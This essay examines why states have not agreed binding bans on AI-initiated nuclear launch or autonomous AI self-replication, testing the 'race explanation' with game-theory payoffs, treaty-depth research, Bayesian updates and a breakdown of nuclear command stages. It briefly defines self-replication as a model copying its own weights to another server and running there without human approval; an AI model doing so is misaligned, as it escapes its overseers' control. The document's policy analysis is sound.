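# Low-cost AI prohibitions that states did not agree, and what they show about the race explanation

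## The proposed prohibitions and the race explanation

In debates about international AI regulation, a red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states would prohibit regardless of its benefits. Scientists, campaigners and some governments have proposed many. Hardly anyone openly opposes two of the proposed bans, one on letting an AI system start a nuclear launch and the other on autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system makes and runs copies of itself without human approval. Yet by December 2026 no treaty or protocol contained either ban.

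The usual explanation for the lack of binding limits on AI, the race explanation, is that states reject them mainly because they fear falling behind a rival, and above all because the United States and China fear falling behind each other. This does not easily account for the lack of agreement on the two bans, since it is hard to see what a state would gain by being the only one to break them. If fear of losing the race blocks agreement, states should by now have agreed to a limit that would not set them back in the race. Whether that reasoning works depends on whether the bans would leave states at little disadvantage, whether any state refused them, and what else might have stopped them.

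Support in principle is well documented for the nuclear ban. The United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks (2026). India told a United Nations disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should take that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Support for a ban on self-replication is less well documented. Campaigners cite an agreement among senior Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024, but governments' silence on the ban does not necessarily mean they support it.

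### Uses and behaviours

A prohibited use is something people do with an AI system, while a prohibited behaviour is something the system itself does, possibly against the wishes of everyone involved. A general staff engages in a prohibited use as soon as it gives a computer launch authority, even if the computer never fires anything. A model engages in a prohibited behaviour if it copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server and starts running there, even if nobody told it to.

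Supporters of red lines distinguish bans on uses of AI from bans on AI behaviours in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website. A ban on a use restricts whoever deploys or operates the system, which may still be able to do the forbidden thing. A ban on a behaviour requires the developer to build the system so that it will not do the thing even under instruction, and to show this before release. Some subjects are covered by both kinds of ban. For example, the essay has one rule against people directing an AI to impersonate someone and another against systems passing themselves off as human.

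The nuclear ban would therefore apply directly to governments, only a handful of which have nuclear weapons. The self-replication ban would involve governments less directly, because they would have to police companies, which would in turn have to predict what their models will do. According to the essay, self-replication is at least easier to define than something like "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable act. The essay is less optimistic about whether the developers of today's language models can show that their systems will stay inside a given red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot".

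### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The deadline of December 2026 comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign that the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced on 22 September 2025 at the high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society (an AI governance non-profit) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran it. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), counted more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed.

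The signatories are prominent and fairly international. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted at the time that the chief executives of the three companies did not sign. The politicians were mostly former office-holders or members of legislatures, so hardly anyone on the list could commit a state to anything.

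The Call's signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not specify the lines. On their website, the organisers list ten examples, six uses of AI and four AI behaviours, but say they do not endorse any in particular, because scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. Governments therefore never had a text from the Call to accept or reject.

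As worded in the examples, both bans are broader than the short versions people usually discuss. The nuclear example covers launch authority and also "critical command-and-control decisions", which include more than the order to fire. The self-replication example would prohibit developing systems *capable* of replicating "or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. It therefore bans a capability as well as an act, and it covers self-improvement, which a company hoping to automate its own research might well want. People who say these bans would require little sacrifice presumably mean the narrow versions.

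The campaign was similarly loose about its deadline. The Call demands an agreement with enforcement by the end of 2026, about fifteen months after its launch, but the organisers' own next steps were far more modest. By the same date, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty. Since the campaign's own plan did not include a finished treaty by December 2026, the absence of one is weak evidence that rivalry, or anything else, prevented it.

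The slower timetable also slipped. The organisers had counted on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, to produce a document summarising clear red lines. The second Dialogue is not due until May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. In late November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a multilateral framework and gave them another year to do so, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

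The organisers expected that states could agree on red lines despite their rivalry, whereas according to the race explanation, rivalry prevents agreement. On their website they describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", reasoning that even hostile governments want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders.

### What the race explanation claims

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans gave the textbook version of the race explanation in February 2026, at a summit in Spain on the military use of AI. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but are reluctant to restrict their own capabilities relative to their adversaries. He told Reuters that Russia and China are moving very fast. The Greek outlet InfoCom carried his remarks in *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026).

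In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between holding back and pressing on. Each does better by pressing on whatever the other does, because it gains an advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids falling behind one that presses on. So both press on, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" as part of his case against slowing development while the United States is ahead. The Brussels Times commentary *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) explains why China would also resist a slowdown. China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States, so slowing down now would mean accepting a limit on its progress just as its advantages begin to matter. A slowdown confined to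 American laboratories would handicap only the United States.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, gives a similar-sounding but different version of the race explanation. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats restraint as rational only where each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. In a true prisoner's dilemma, such confidence would not help, because each side does best by cheating while its rival holds back, and only a penalty for cheating would change that. If Wagman is right, the states lack confidence in each other's restraint, and good monitoring could supply it. Her version therefore overlaps with a different explanation, about verification.

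Almost all of these statements concern the general pace of AI or military capability. Neither Trump nor Brekelmans was explaining why there is no treaty on AI and nuclear launch. The source that comes closest to applying the race explanation to the two bans themselves is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The participants discussed a ban on any AI system able to trigger a nuclear launch by itself. The first hurdle to military red lines listed in the summary is nations' fear that limits on themselves will bring "strategic disadvantage". Participants discussed self-replication as part of loss of control, where they thought any universal rule would first require coordination between the United States and China, which would be hard to get. They also expected governments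 and companies to claim exemptions in the name of winning the race. The session ran under a rule of non-attribution, so readers cannot tell how many people held these views or whether any of them spoke for a government.

People who cite the race can mean claims of three quite different strengths.

The boldest version of the race explanation is that rivalry is the only obstacle to agreement. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, a contributor says, "Countries can't impose restraints because of other countries." Taken literally, this implies that states will agree wherever they have no competitive stake, so a single low-cost ban that failed for another reason would refute it. The contributor does not seem to mean it that literally. The same article describes the US and China cooperating on incident notification and perhaps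 on common testing standards, and the contributor's pessimism is about limits on capability.

The middle claim is that rivalry is the main obstacle, though not the only one. The definition above makes this claim with the word "mainly", and it is probably what most people have in mind. One stalled ban cannot refute it, but the claim implies that, other things being equal, bans that require states to give up little should get further, and sooner, than bans that require them to give up a lot.

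The weakest claim is that rivalry is one obstacle among several. The London participants held something like this view, since they also listed corporate lobbying, disputes over definitions, stalemate in UN bodies, and the difficulty of telling whether a human supervisor is thinking or merely rubber-stamping. The War on the Rocks analysts likewise listed US–Chinese rivalry alongside a general loss of interest in arms control, the difficulty of detecting cheating, and deep uncertainty about how valuable military AI will be. This claim is very likely true, but it does little to explain any particular outcome because it is compatible with nearly all of them.

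Some evidence may only partly support the race explanation. Transformer expected the Global Call to achieve little "largely due to American opposition", and quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which criticizes international efforts for promoting burdensome regulations and cultural agendas at odds with American values. That criticism seems to reflect a dislike of regulation and foreign rule-making, which the administration could have even if China had no AI industry. But the same passage also criticizes the influence of Chinese companies, which fits the race explanation.

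### From national policy to treaty

Governments can commit themselves to a red line in several ways, which form a rough ladder.

National policy is the least binding kind of commitment, because a government declares what it will or won't do and can change its mind alone. India's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is an example. In October 2026 India said it was ready to turn the pledge into a multilateral legal arrangement, which would make the same promise a commitment of the most binding kind. A domestic statute such as the European Union's AI Act binds the companies under it, but it gives other states no right to complain if the legislature repeals it.

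The next type is a joint statement by two or more governments. Examples are the 2024 US–Chinese sentence on nuclear weapons and the call for control of frontier AI models that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. The call had 22 endorsements at its launch, none of them American or Chinese. It proposes that states explore a new institution under the UN but creates no obligations, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

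A General Assembly resolution involves every UN member and needs only a majority, but on matters like these it is a recommendation, even for the states that vote for it. Such a text can remain non-binding for years. UN experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for conduct in cyberspace in 2015, and the Assembly endorsed them. States reaffirmed them in 2021, and the arrangement is still non-binding, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

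A political declaration usually contains more detailed undertakings, which states negotiate and then endorse individually. The summit where Brekelmans spoke produced one with twenty principles on military AI, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China were not among them. InfoCom cites Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher, who observed that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies even though the declaration was not binding. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which fits poorly with an explanation based on fear of rivals.

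A treaty, or a protocol to one, ranks highest and creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. One example is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The order is approximate. A one-sentence statement by two nuclear powers may be a stronger restraint than a resolution passed by a hundred states without nuclear weapons, and joint statements and political declarations are not clearly distinct.

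"Not agreed" and "not binding" are therefore different outcomes, and states can also agree only to keep negotiating. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, in a text weakened by Russian opposition, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States and China have agreed on a principle on AI and nuclear launch but have not made it law. The organisers of the Global Call correctly describe that principle as "already agreed upon", although the 2024 sentence is narrower than the ban they propose. On self-replication, they can cite scientists but no agreement between governments. Rivalry could explain why the United States and China have not made the nuclear principle binding without explaining why governments have not agreed on a principle against self-replication, or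 the reverse.

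## The argument from cheap bans, step by step

The case against the race explanation has four steps.

1. If fear of falling behind a rival were what stops states from accepting binding limits on AI, they would agree to bans that cost them no competitive advantage.
2. Banning AI-initiated nuclear launch and autonomous self-replication would cost them no competitive advantage.
3. They have not agreed to either ban in binding form.
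4. So something other than fear of falling behind is also stopping them.

This is a reconstruction. Several analysts have published parts of the argument, but none of them joins the parts up in this way.

Step 1 resembles a forecast that some experts made before President Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023. They expected the two leaders to agree to keep AI out of nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons). Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, said that any deal with China at the time would be "low-hanging fruit", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

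The leaders made no such deal that month. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* pointed out that the United States had already promised, on its own, to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must authorise any use of the weapons. A deal therefore would not have required it to "give up" anything. There was still no deal, even though at least one side had nothing to give up, and that is most of the argument. But the article drew nearly the opposite lesson, that binding agreements, even very narrow ones, will be hard to get among states pursuing military AI.

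The same failure could mean that something besides rivalry prevented agreement, or that rivalry is so strong that it blocks even promises that require states to give up nothing. Step 1 assumes the second reading is false, so most of the argument's problems start there.

Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims, and both need qualifying. Step 2 presumably holds only for the narrow versions of the bans, because the self-replication ban can also cover self-improvement, as it does in the scientists' own proposal, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Step 3 depends on its last three words, because *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that Biden and Xi jointly affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024. In November 2026, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) still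 described nuclear launch by AI as something governments find relatively easy to disavow but have not formally committed to renounce.

### What the argument can prove

If steps 2 and 3 are true, rivalry is not necessary for a ban to fail, because a ban can fail even when no state has a competitive reason to refuse it. Rivalry might still be sufficient to block a costly ban, just as rain can stop a cricket match even though matches are sometimes abandoned on dry days. Cheap bans are poor evidence about whether rivalry alone would block a costly one.

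The race explanation is mostly about limits that would require states to give up something valuable. According to Chatham House, the key goal of the US–Chinese competition is artificial general intelligence or "superintelligence", which would give the winner an advantage its rivals could not match. Letting a computer fire its missiles brings a state no closer to that goal. Someone can therefore accept all four steps and still believe that rivalry alone would defeat a cap on training powerful models.

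The argument refutes the claim that rivalry is the only obstacle to agreement. If rivalry is only the main obstacle, step 1 is too strong, because states would be more likely to agree to low-cost bans than to costly ones but might still reject both. The failure of low-cost bans is evidence against this weaker claim too, and the question is how strong that evidence is.

One could also reject step 1 outright, because governments may not consider each ban separately and ask what they would lose by it, as the step assumes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an "arms race frame" in which every major player professes support for responsible AI while concrete constraints end up "deferred, diluted, or displaced", and it makes no exception for constraints under which states would lose little. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the related claim that racing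 would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate even on essential safety research. If rivalry works as a habit of suspicion in this way, it could block a ban even when states would lose nothing by it.

This version of the race explanation survives the argument, but it is hard to test. If rivalry can block bans whether or not they require states to give anything up, we can't infer much about why a ban failed from the fact that it did. It also can't be quite right as a universal rule, because Biden and Xi affirmed the nuclear principle in 2024, when their countries were already racing. A defender would have to explain why habitual suspicion blocks treaties but not single-sentence statements.

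### When breaking the ban pays

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a compact formal version of the race explanation. Each country's security depends on its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient":

security of country i = capability of i − ψ × capability of j, with ψ greater than 0.

Because ψ is positive, a country that pauses while its opponent continues loses security, even if pausing makes its own systems safer. Both countries therefore cut safety to the minimum.

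In a simple example, two states, A and B, each start with 3 points and can either keep or break a ban. If only one breaks it, that state gains a 2-point advantage and the other loses 2 points. If both break it, neither gains an advantage. Each breach also creates a danger that takes 1 point from each state. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
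|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| A breaks the ban | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps the ban, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the ban, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Breaking the ban is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma of the kind Brekelmans described.

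A treaty could help both states a lot here by raising each one's payoff from 1 to 3 points, but only if cheating brought a penalty. If the states face this choice repeatedly, retaliation can provide that penalty. A state that cheats once gets 4 points, but if its rival responds by breaking the ban for one round, the cheating state gets only 1 point in that round. Its total over the two rounds is 5 points, compared with 6 if both states had kept the ban.

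Retaliation does not work if a single breach can decide the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility that a state might risk catastrophe for a chance at decisive advantage, which would make AI development agreements that rely only on verification unstable. The paper suggests judging such an agreement's stability by how much the first state to defect would increase its chance of winning the race. By that measure, a ban on something that gives no advantage should be about as stable as an agreement can be.

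### When both sides would abstain anyway

Without the 2 points of advantage, and with everything else the same, a breach still creates a danger that takes 1 point from each state, but the state that commits it gains nothing. If steps 1 and 2 are right about the two bans, this roughly describes both of them.

| | B keeps the ban | B breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | A 3, B 3 | A 2, B 2 |
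| A breaks the ban | A 2, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |

Keeping the ban is now better for A whatever B does, since A gets 3 instead of 2 if B keeps it and 2 instead of 1 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both states keep the ban and get 3 each, without a treaty or threats.

Neither state has any reason to refuse a treaty, which appears to support step 1, but neither has much reason to sign one, because each gets a payoff of 3 with or without it. Any benefit from signing must come from something the table leaves out. This is mainly reassurance value, which is what a state gains when others formally promise not to do something it already expects them to avoid.

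Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will break the ban in spite of its own interests, perhaps because B misjudges the technology. A breach by B would cost A 1 point, so the expected loss is 0.1. If a treaty would cut the chance to 5%, it is worth 0.05 to A. Against this A has to set what making the treaty would cost, and it will sign only if

reassurance value > cost of negotiation + cost of inspection + precedent cost.

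With these numbers, a combined cost of 0.06 is enough to stop the treaty, because the treaty would be worth only 0.05 to each state. In the prisoner's dilemma, an effective treaty would be worth 2 points to each state, so it could justify much higher costs. States can therefore have less reason to put a cheap ban in a treaty, even though such a ban is easier to accept.

That comparison depends on the size of the danger, and 1 point may be far too low for nuclear launch. If A would lose 100 points from a breach, the same treaty would be worth 5 points, and A should put up with a good deal of diplomatic trouble to get it. But this assumes that a treaty would halve the chance of a breach. A government may doubt that, either because it already trusts self-interest to restrain its rival or because it doesn't trust its rival to keep the treaty.

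Negotiating a ban takes up diplomats' time and may also require concessions. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the economist Thomas Schelling's trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperating and each side's wish for the best terms it can get. This trade-off can arise even over a ban that suits every side. According to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), keeping AI out of nuclear command and control was never an enticing bargaining point for China, because the United States had already committed itself to human control. China would have been making concessions in exchange for a commitment it already had.

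The Lawfare contributor adds a possible psychological explanation, "reactive devaluation", in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. This could make even a promise that requires no sacrifice look like a bad deal.

Besides costing money, inspection can threaten the inspected state's security. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main impediment to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected. According to a Belfer Center summary of related work by Vaynman, the information that shows a state is keeping its promise can also reveal its other capabilities, or targets. Inspectors who wanted to be sure that no computer could launch a missile would presumably need to look inside some of the most secret systems a state has.

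Precedent cost is what a state expects to lose later because accepting one limit makes further limits harder to refuse. A government might not object to the launch ban itself but still worry about which ban its critics would ask for next.

Step 1 therefore has to assume that, even when states would give up no advantage under a ban, making the agreement is a small burden compared with what it is worth to them. Analysts in War on the Rocks make a similar point about arms control, that mutual interests can be insufficient because agreements also have to balance transparency against secrecy.

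The original wording is defensible if the "something else" in step 4 includes the time and effort of making an agreement, but this makes the conclusion rather uninformative. The "something else" might only be that officials gave other work priority over drafting a treaty against something nobody was planning.

The reason for refusing might also turn out to be rivalry. If a state refuses inspection because its rival would learn where to aim, it would give up little by obeying the ban, but the agreement would put it at a competitive disadvantage. The state is then refusing because it fears giving a rival an edge, rather than because it wants to do the forbidden thing. That fear is still close to what most people mean by the race explanation.

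Reassurance is worth more when a state's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) models the wider AI race this way. Each side gets 5 if neither races and somewhere between 0 and 3 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best by matching its rival's choice, which game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A believable promise to hold back could move both sides from racing to holding back, and each would gain more than 2 points.

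These payoffs depend on the paper's view that racing is dangerous even for the winner. If governments come to share that view, a promise about the race as a whole could be worth far more to them than a promise about nuclear launch, which covers something each side would avoid anyway. So states could neglect a ban that requires little sacrifice and still take a more demanding one seriously, the reverse of what step 1 suggests.

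### Treaties that ask for little

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why a good record of keeping treaties can be misleading. They were answering what they call the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states generally comply with their agreements although hardly anyone enforces them. These scholars concluded that enforcement matters little and that most violations come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They therefore expected better dispute settlement, technical help and more openness to do more good than punishment.

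Downs and colleagues accept the finding but think selection explains it. They use the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating ones they expect somebody to keep breaking.

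To allow for this, they measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most treaties require only modest departures, so states gain little by cheating and there is little need for enforcement.

In a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, deeper tariff cuts require stronger threats of retaliation, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. To sustain a 5% cut, each country has to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of retaliating forever cannot sustain a cut of much more than 37%.

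Their historical examples fit reasonably well. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. By contrast, when trade rules became more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties for breaking them.

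The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with this argument. The START treaty cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that some deep agreements without enforcement exist, but they doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet political system, whose behaviour without a treaty would be the basis for comparison, was disappearing.

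This work gives step 1 some support. If most treaties of this type require little, then low demands have not stopped states from signing them, and governments must sometimes have thought them worth the effort. Downs and colleagues say that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. On that view, a cheap ban looks like a sensible place to start.

But this evidence comes only from signed treaties, so it does not show how many equally shallow proposals failed, perhaps because no foreign ministry saw a point in them. Unless we know how often bans that require little of states fail, we cannot say how surprising it is that these two did.

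*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) applies much the same reasoning to the nuclear ban. It argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to an AI. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the promise had almost no depth. The article calls such measures "purely symbolic" and would prefer that governments address weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

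Calling the agreement "easy" seems a bit strong. American officials had hoped for agreement on nuclear command and control in 2023 and did not even secure formal talks on it. If the leaders had nothing at stake, it is odd that agreeing on the sentence took another year. Still, a year is not long in arms control, and low depth would explain why neither government seems to have hurried to turn the sentence into a treaty.

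### What a formal promise can add

A ban that nobody wants to break today can still be more than symbolic, because a formal promise can reassure other states and make it harder for the next government to change course. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025) says the Biden–Xi sentence sent an important signal, although it was only a political declaration. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control as a first step towards mutual security.

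As Biden was about to leave office, Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* noted that his successor, Donald Trump, might continue with the statement, since he had voiced the same worry, or might equally hold back from an agreement to use it in negotiations. A treaty would not have removed that uncertainty, but there would have been a formal commitment for a new president to withdraw from.

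Scholars have long disputed how much legal form adds. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes how realist approaches to international relations had long kept research on compliance at the margins, until other perspectives suggested that international law and institutions matter. Any effect is limited, because treaties can expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

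The reply also creates a problem for step 2. Binding a successor is useful only if the successor might want to do what the ban forbids. But in that case the ban may require a real sacrifice, and a cautious government has a reason not to sign. The government may be sure that it does not want AI involved in the launch decision now but be much less sure about 2040. Perry World House lists the desire to keep flexibility early in a technology's development among the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, though it thinks people often overstate such obstacles.

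Supporters of the argument therefore can't fully maintain both that the ban takes nothing from governments and that a treaty would be useful. A treaty adds little unless some government might want to break the ban, in which case the ban does take something away. Between these extremes, a treaty could guard against a small chance of a very bad decision while taking away almost nothing that a sensible government would want. The nuclear ban could well be such a case, but someone who thinks so should say how small the chance is and why other governments ought to see it the same way.

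### How much the failure should change anyone's mind

Step 1 holds only as a tendency, so the argument works better as a reason to revise a probability than as a proof. The calculation below is illustrative because nobody has measured these probabilities, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

Someone might start with odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, that rivalry is the main obstacle to binding limits on AI. If it is, states have a fair chance of agreeing to a cheap ban, but the ban could still fail for some lesser reason, so they might put the chance of failure at 60%. If the main obstacle is something else, such as a general dislike of treaties, it would probably stop cheap and costly bans alike, so they might put the chance of failure at 90%.

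The ban then fails. To update, multiply each side of the odds by the chance of failure on that side:

2 × 0.6 : 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 : 0.9 = 4 : 3.

This person's probability that rivalry is the main obstacle falls noticeably, from 67% to 57%, but they still think that is more likely than not. Someone more confident, who started at odds of 9 to 1, would end at 6 to 1, a fall from 90% to 86%.

If the failure of a cheap ban counts against the race explanation, success would have had to count in its favour. With the same numbers, a cheap ban succeeds 40% of the time if rivalry is the main obstacle and 10% of the time if it is not. A signed treaty would therefore have raised the odds that rivalry is the main obstacle from 2:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89%. By this reasoning, the treaty would have been a sign that rivals cooperate where they give up nothing, though many people would have celebrated it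 as proof that they can cooperate on AI.

The update is weaker if the ban is more burdensome than it looks, or if checking compliance would expose military secrets to a rival. Either would make the ban more likely to fail if rivalry is the main obstacle, so the 60% has to go up. The other figure stays at 90% in the table.

| Chance of failure if rivalry is the main obstacle | Odds after the ban fails | Probability that rivalry is the main obstacle |
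|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| 75% | 5 to 3 | 63% |
| 80% | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 90% | 2 to 1 | 67% |

In the last row, the failure was equally likely under both explanations, so it doesn't favor either one. A hidden cost can matter even to someone who isn't certain it exists. For example, someone who thinks 60% and 90% are equally likely to be the right figure should use the 75% row.

A short deadline has a similar effect. Even the organisers of the Global Call did not plan on a finished treaty by December 2026, so perhaps nearly any ban would have missed the date. If the chance of failure were 90% with rivalry as the main obstacle and 97% without, a failure would lower the probability that rivalry is the main obstacle only from 67% to 65%.

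Updating twice, once for each failed ban, is right only if the second failure is independent evidence. With the original figures, two updates would bring the odds on rivalry to 8 to 9, or 47%, and it would no longer be the more likely explanation. But suppose both bans stalled for a shared reason, such as the same governments being unwilling to start talks on any AI treaty. Then once the first ban had failed, the second was likely to fail under either explanation, and its failure should move the odds much less.

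## What a ban on AI-initiated nuclear launch would cost

What states would give up under this ban depends mostly on how much of nuclear command and control it covers. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, says that leaving the first decision to use nuclear weapons to the president sacrifices relatively little. But he calls it "profoundly wrong" to extend this to a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control, because he expects AI to be hugely useful for detecting attacks.

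### From sensor to launch

The details of how a nuclear launch is ordered are secret and differ between countries, but the sequence is roughly the same. Satellites and radars scan for missile launches, and analysts and computers combine the readings to judge whether an attack is under way. Advisers tell the leader what they think is happening and present options, most of which planners drew up long before. If the leader orders a launch, officers pass on the order with codes that prove it is genuine, and crews fire the weapons.

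This sequence relies on many systems, as Shanahan (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many ordinary military sensors and networks also feed into them, or could do so.

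Leaders may have days or weeks to decide in a slow crisis, but only minutes if they want to launch on warning, which means firing their missiles before the attacker's warheads land. The United States keeps this option, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The report adds that outside observers describe Russia's posture in similar terms, and that Washington says China may be moving towards a launch-on-warning posture.

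### Three versions of the ban

People who want to keep AI away from nuclear weapons may mean any of three rules:

- A decision ban says that no AI system may decide to launch.
- A human-control rule says that people must control every action that is critical to informing the decision or carrying it out.
- A total ban keeps AI out of nuclear command and control altogether.

| Stage | What AI could do | Decision ban | Human-control rule | Total ban |
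|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out missiles in satellite and radar data | Allowed | Allowed under human control | Forbidden |
| Warning | Judge whether an attack is under way | Allowed | Allowed under human control | Forbidden |
| Advice | Rank targets and draft options | Allowed | Allowed under human control | Forbidden |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
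| Order | Check and send the order | Allowed | Allowed under human control | Forbidden |
| Execution | Guide a weapon or choose its target | Allowed after a human decision | Allowed under human control | Forbidden |

A ban on AI-initiated launch would remove very little that governments seem to want. McGuire says that the American system would still work with a human making the decision, even after a strike on the country's leaders, so the ban would mean a few very stressful minutes for the president. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council, adds that a state could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. A secret programme might not show up in published requests, but the finding is consistent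 with governments having little interest in AI-initiated launch.

Even this ban would restrict states more if it covered every launch decision and not only the first. McGuire's estimate covers only the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects commanders to delegate decisions and AI to make many of them, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. A ban on AI deciding any launch at all would therefore rule out something he thinks might happen.

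The wording of the human-control rule comes from a 2022 policy in which the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. How much a state gives up by accepting the rule depends on what counts as critical and as control. If an officer only has to sign the computer's assessment, the state gives up almost nothing. If people have to check the assessment themselves, they may lose much of the time that the software saved.

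Vaddi imagines a president approving an attack plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their own targets. A strict ban would stop nuclear weapons from working this way. McGuire would accept a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because their added military value might be small. Su and colleagues also suggest banning autonomous nuclear systems, but warn that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since states could otherwise call their systems conventional. Militaries would then have to give up much more, because they want autonomy in conventional weapons.

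States would give up the most under a total ban. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi describes software that spots an attack sooner, shows the president which targets other strikes have already destroyed, and might let the United States do the same job with fewer warheads.

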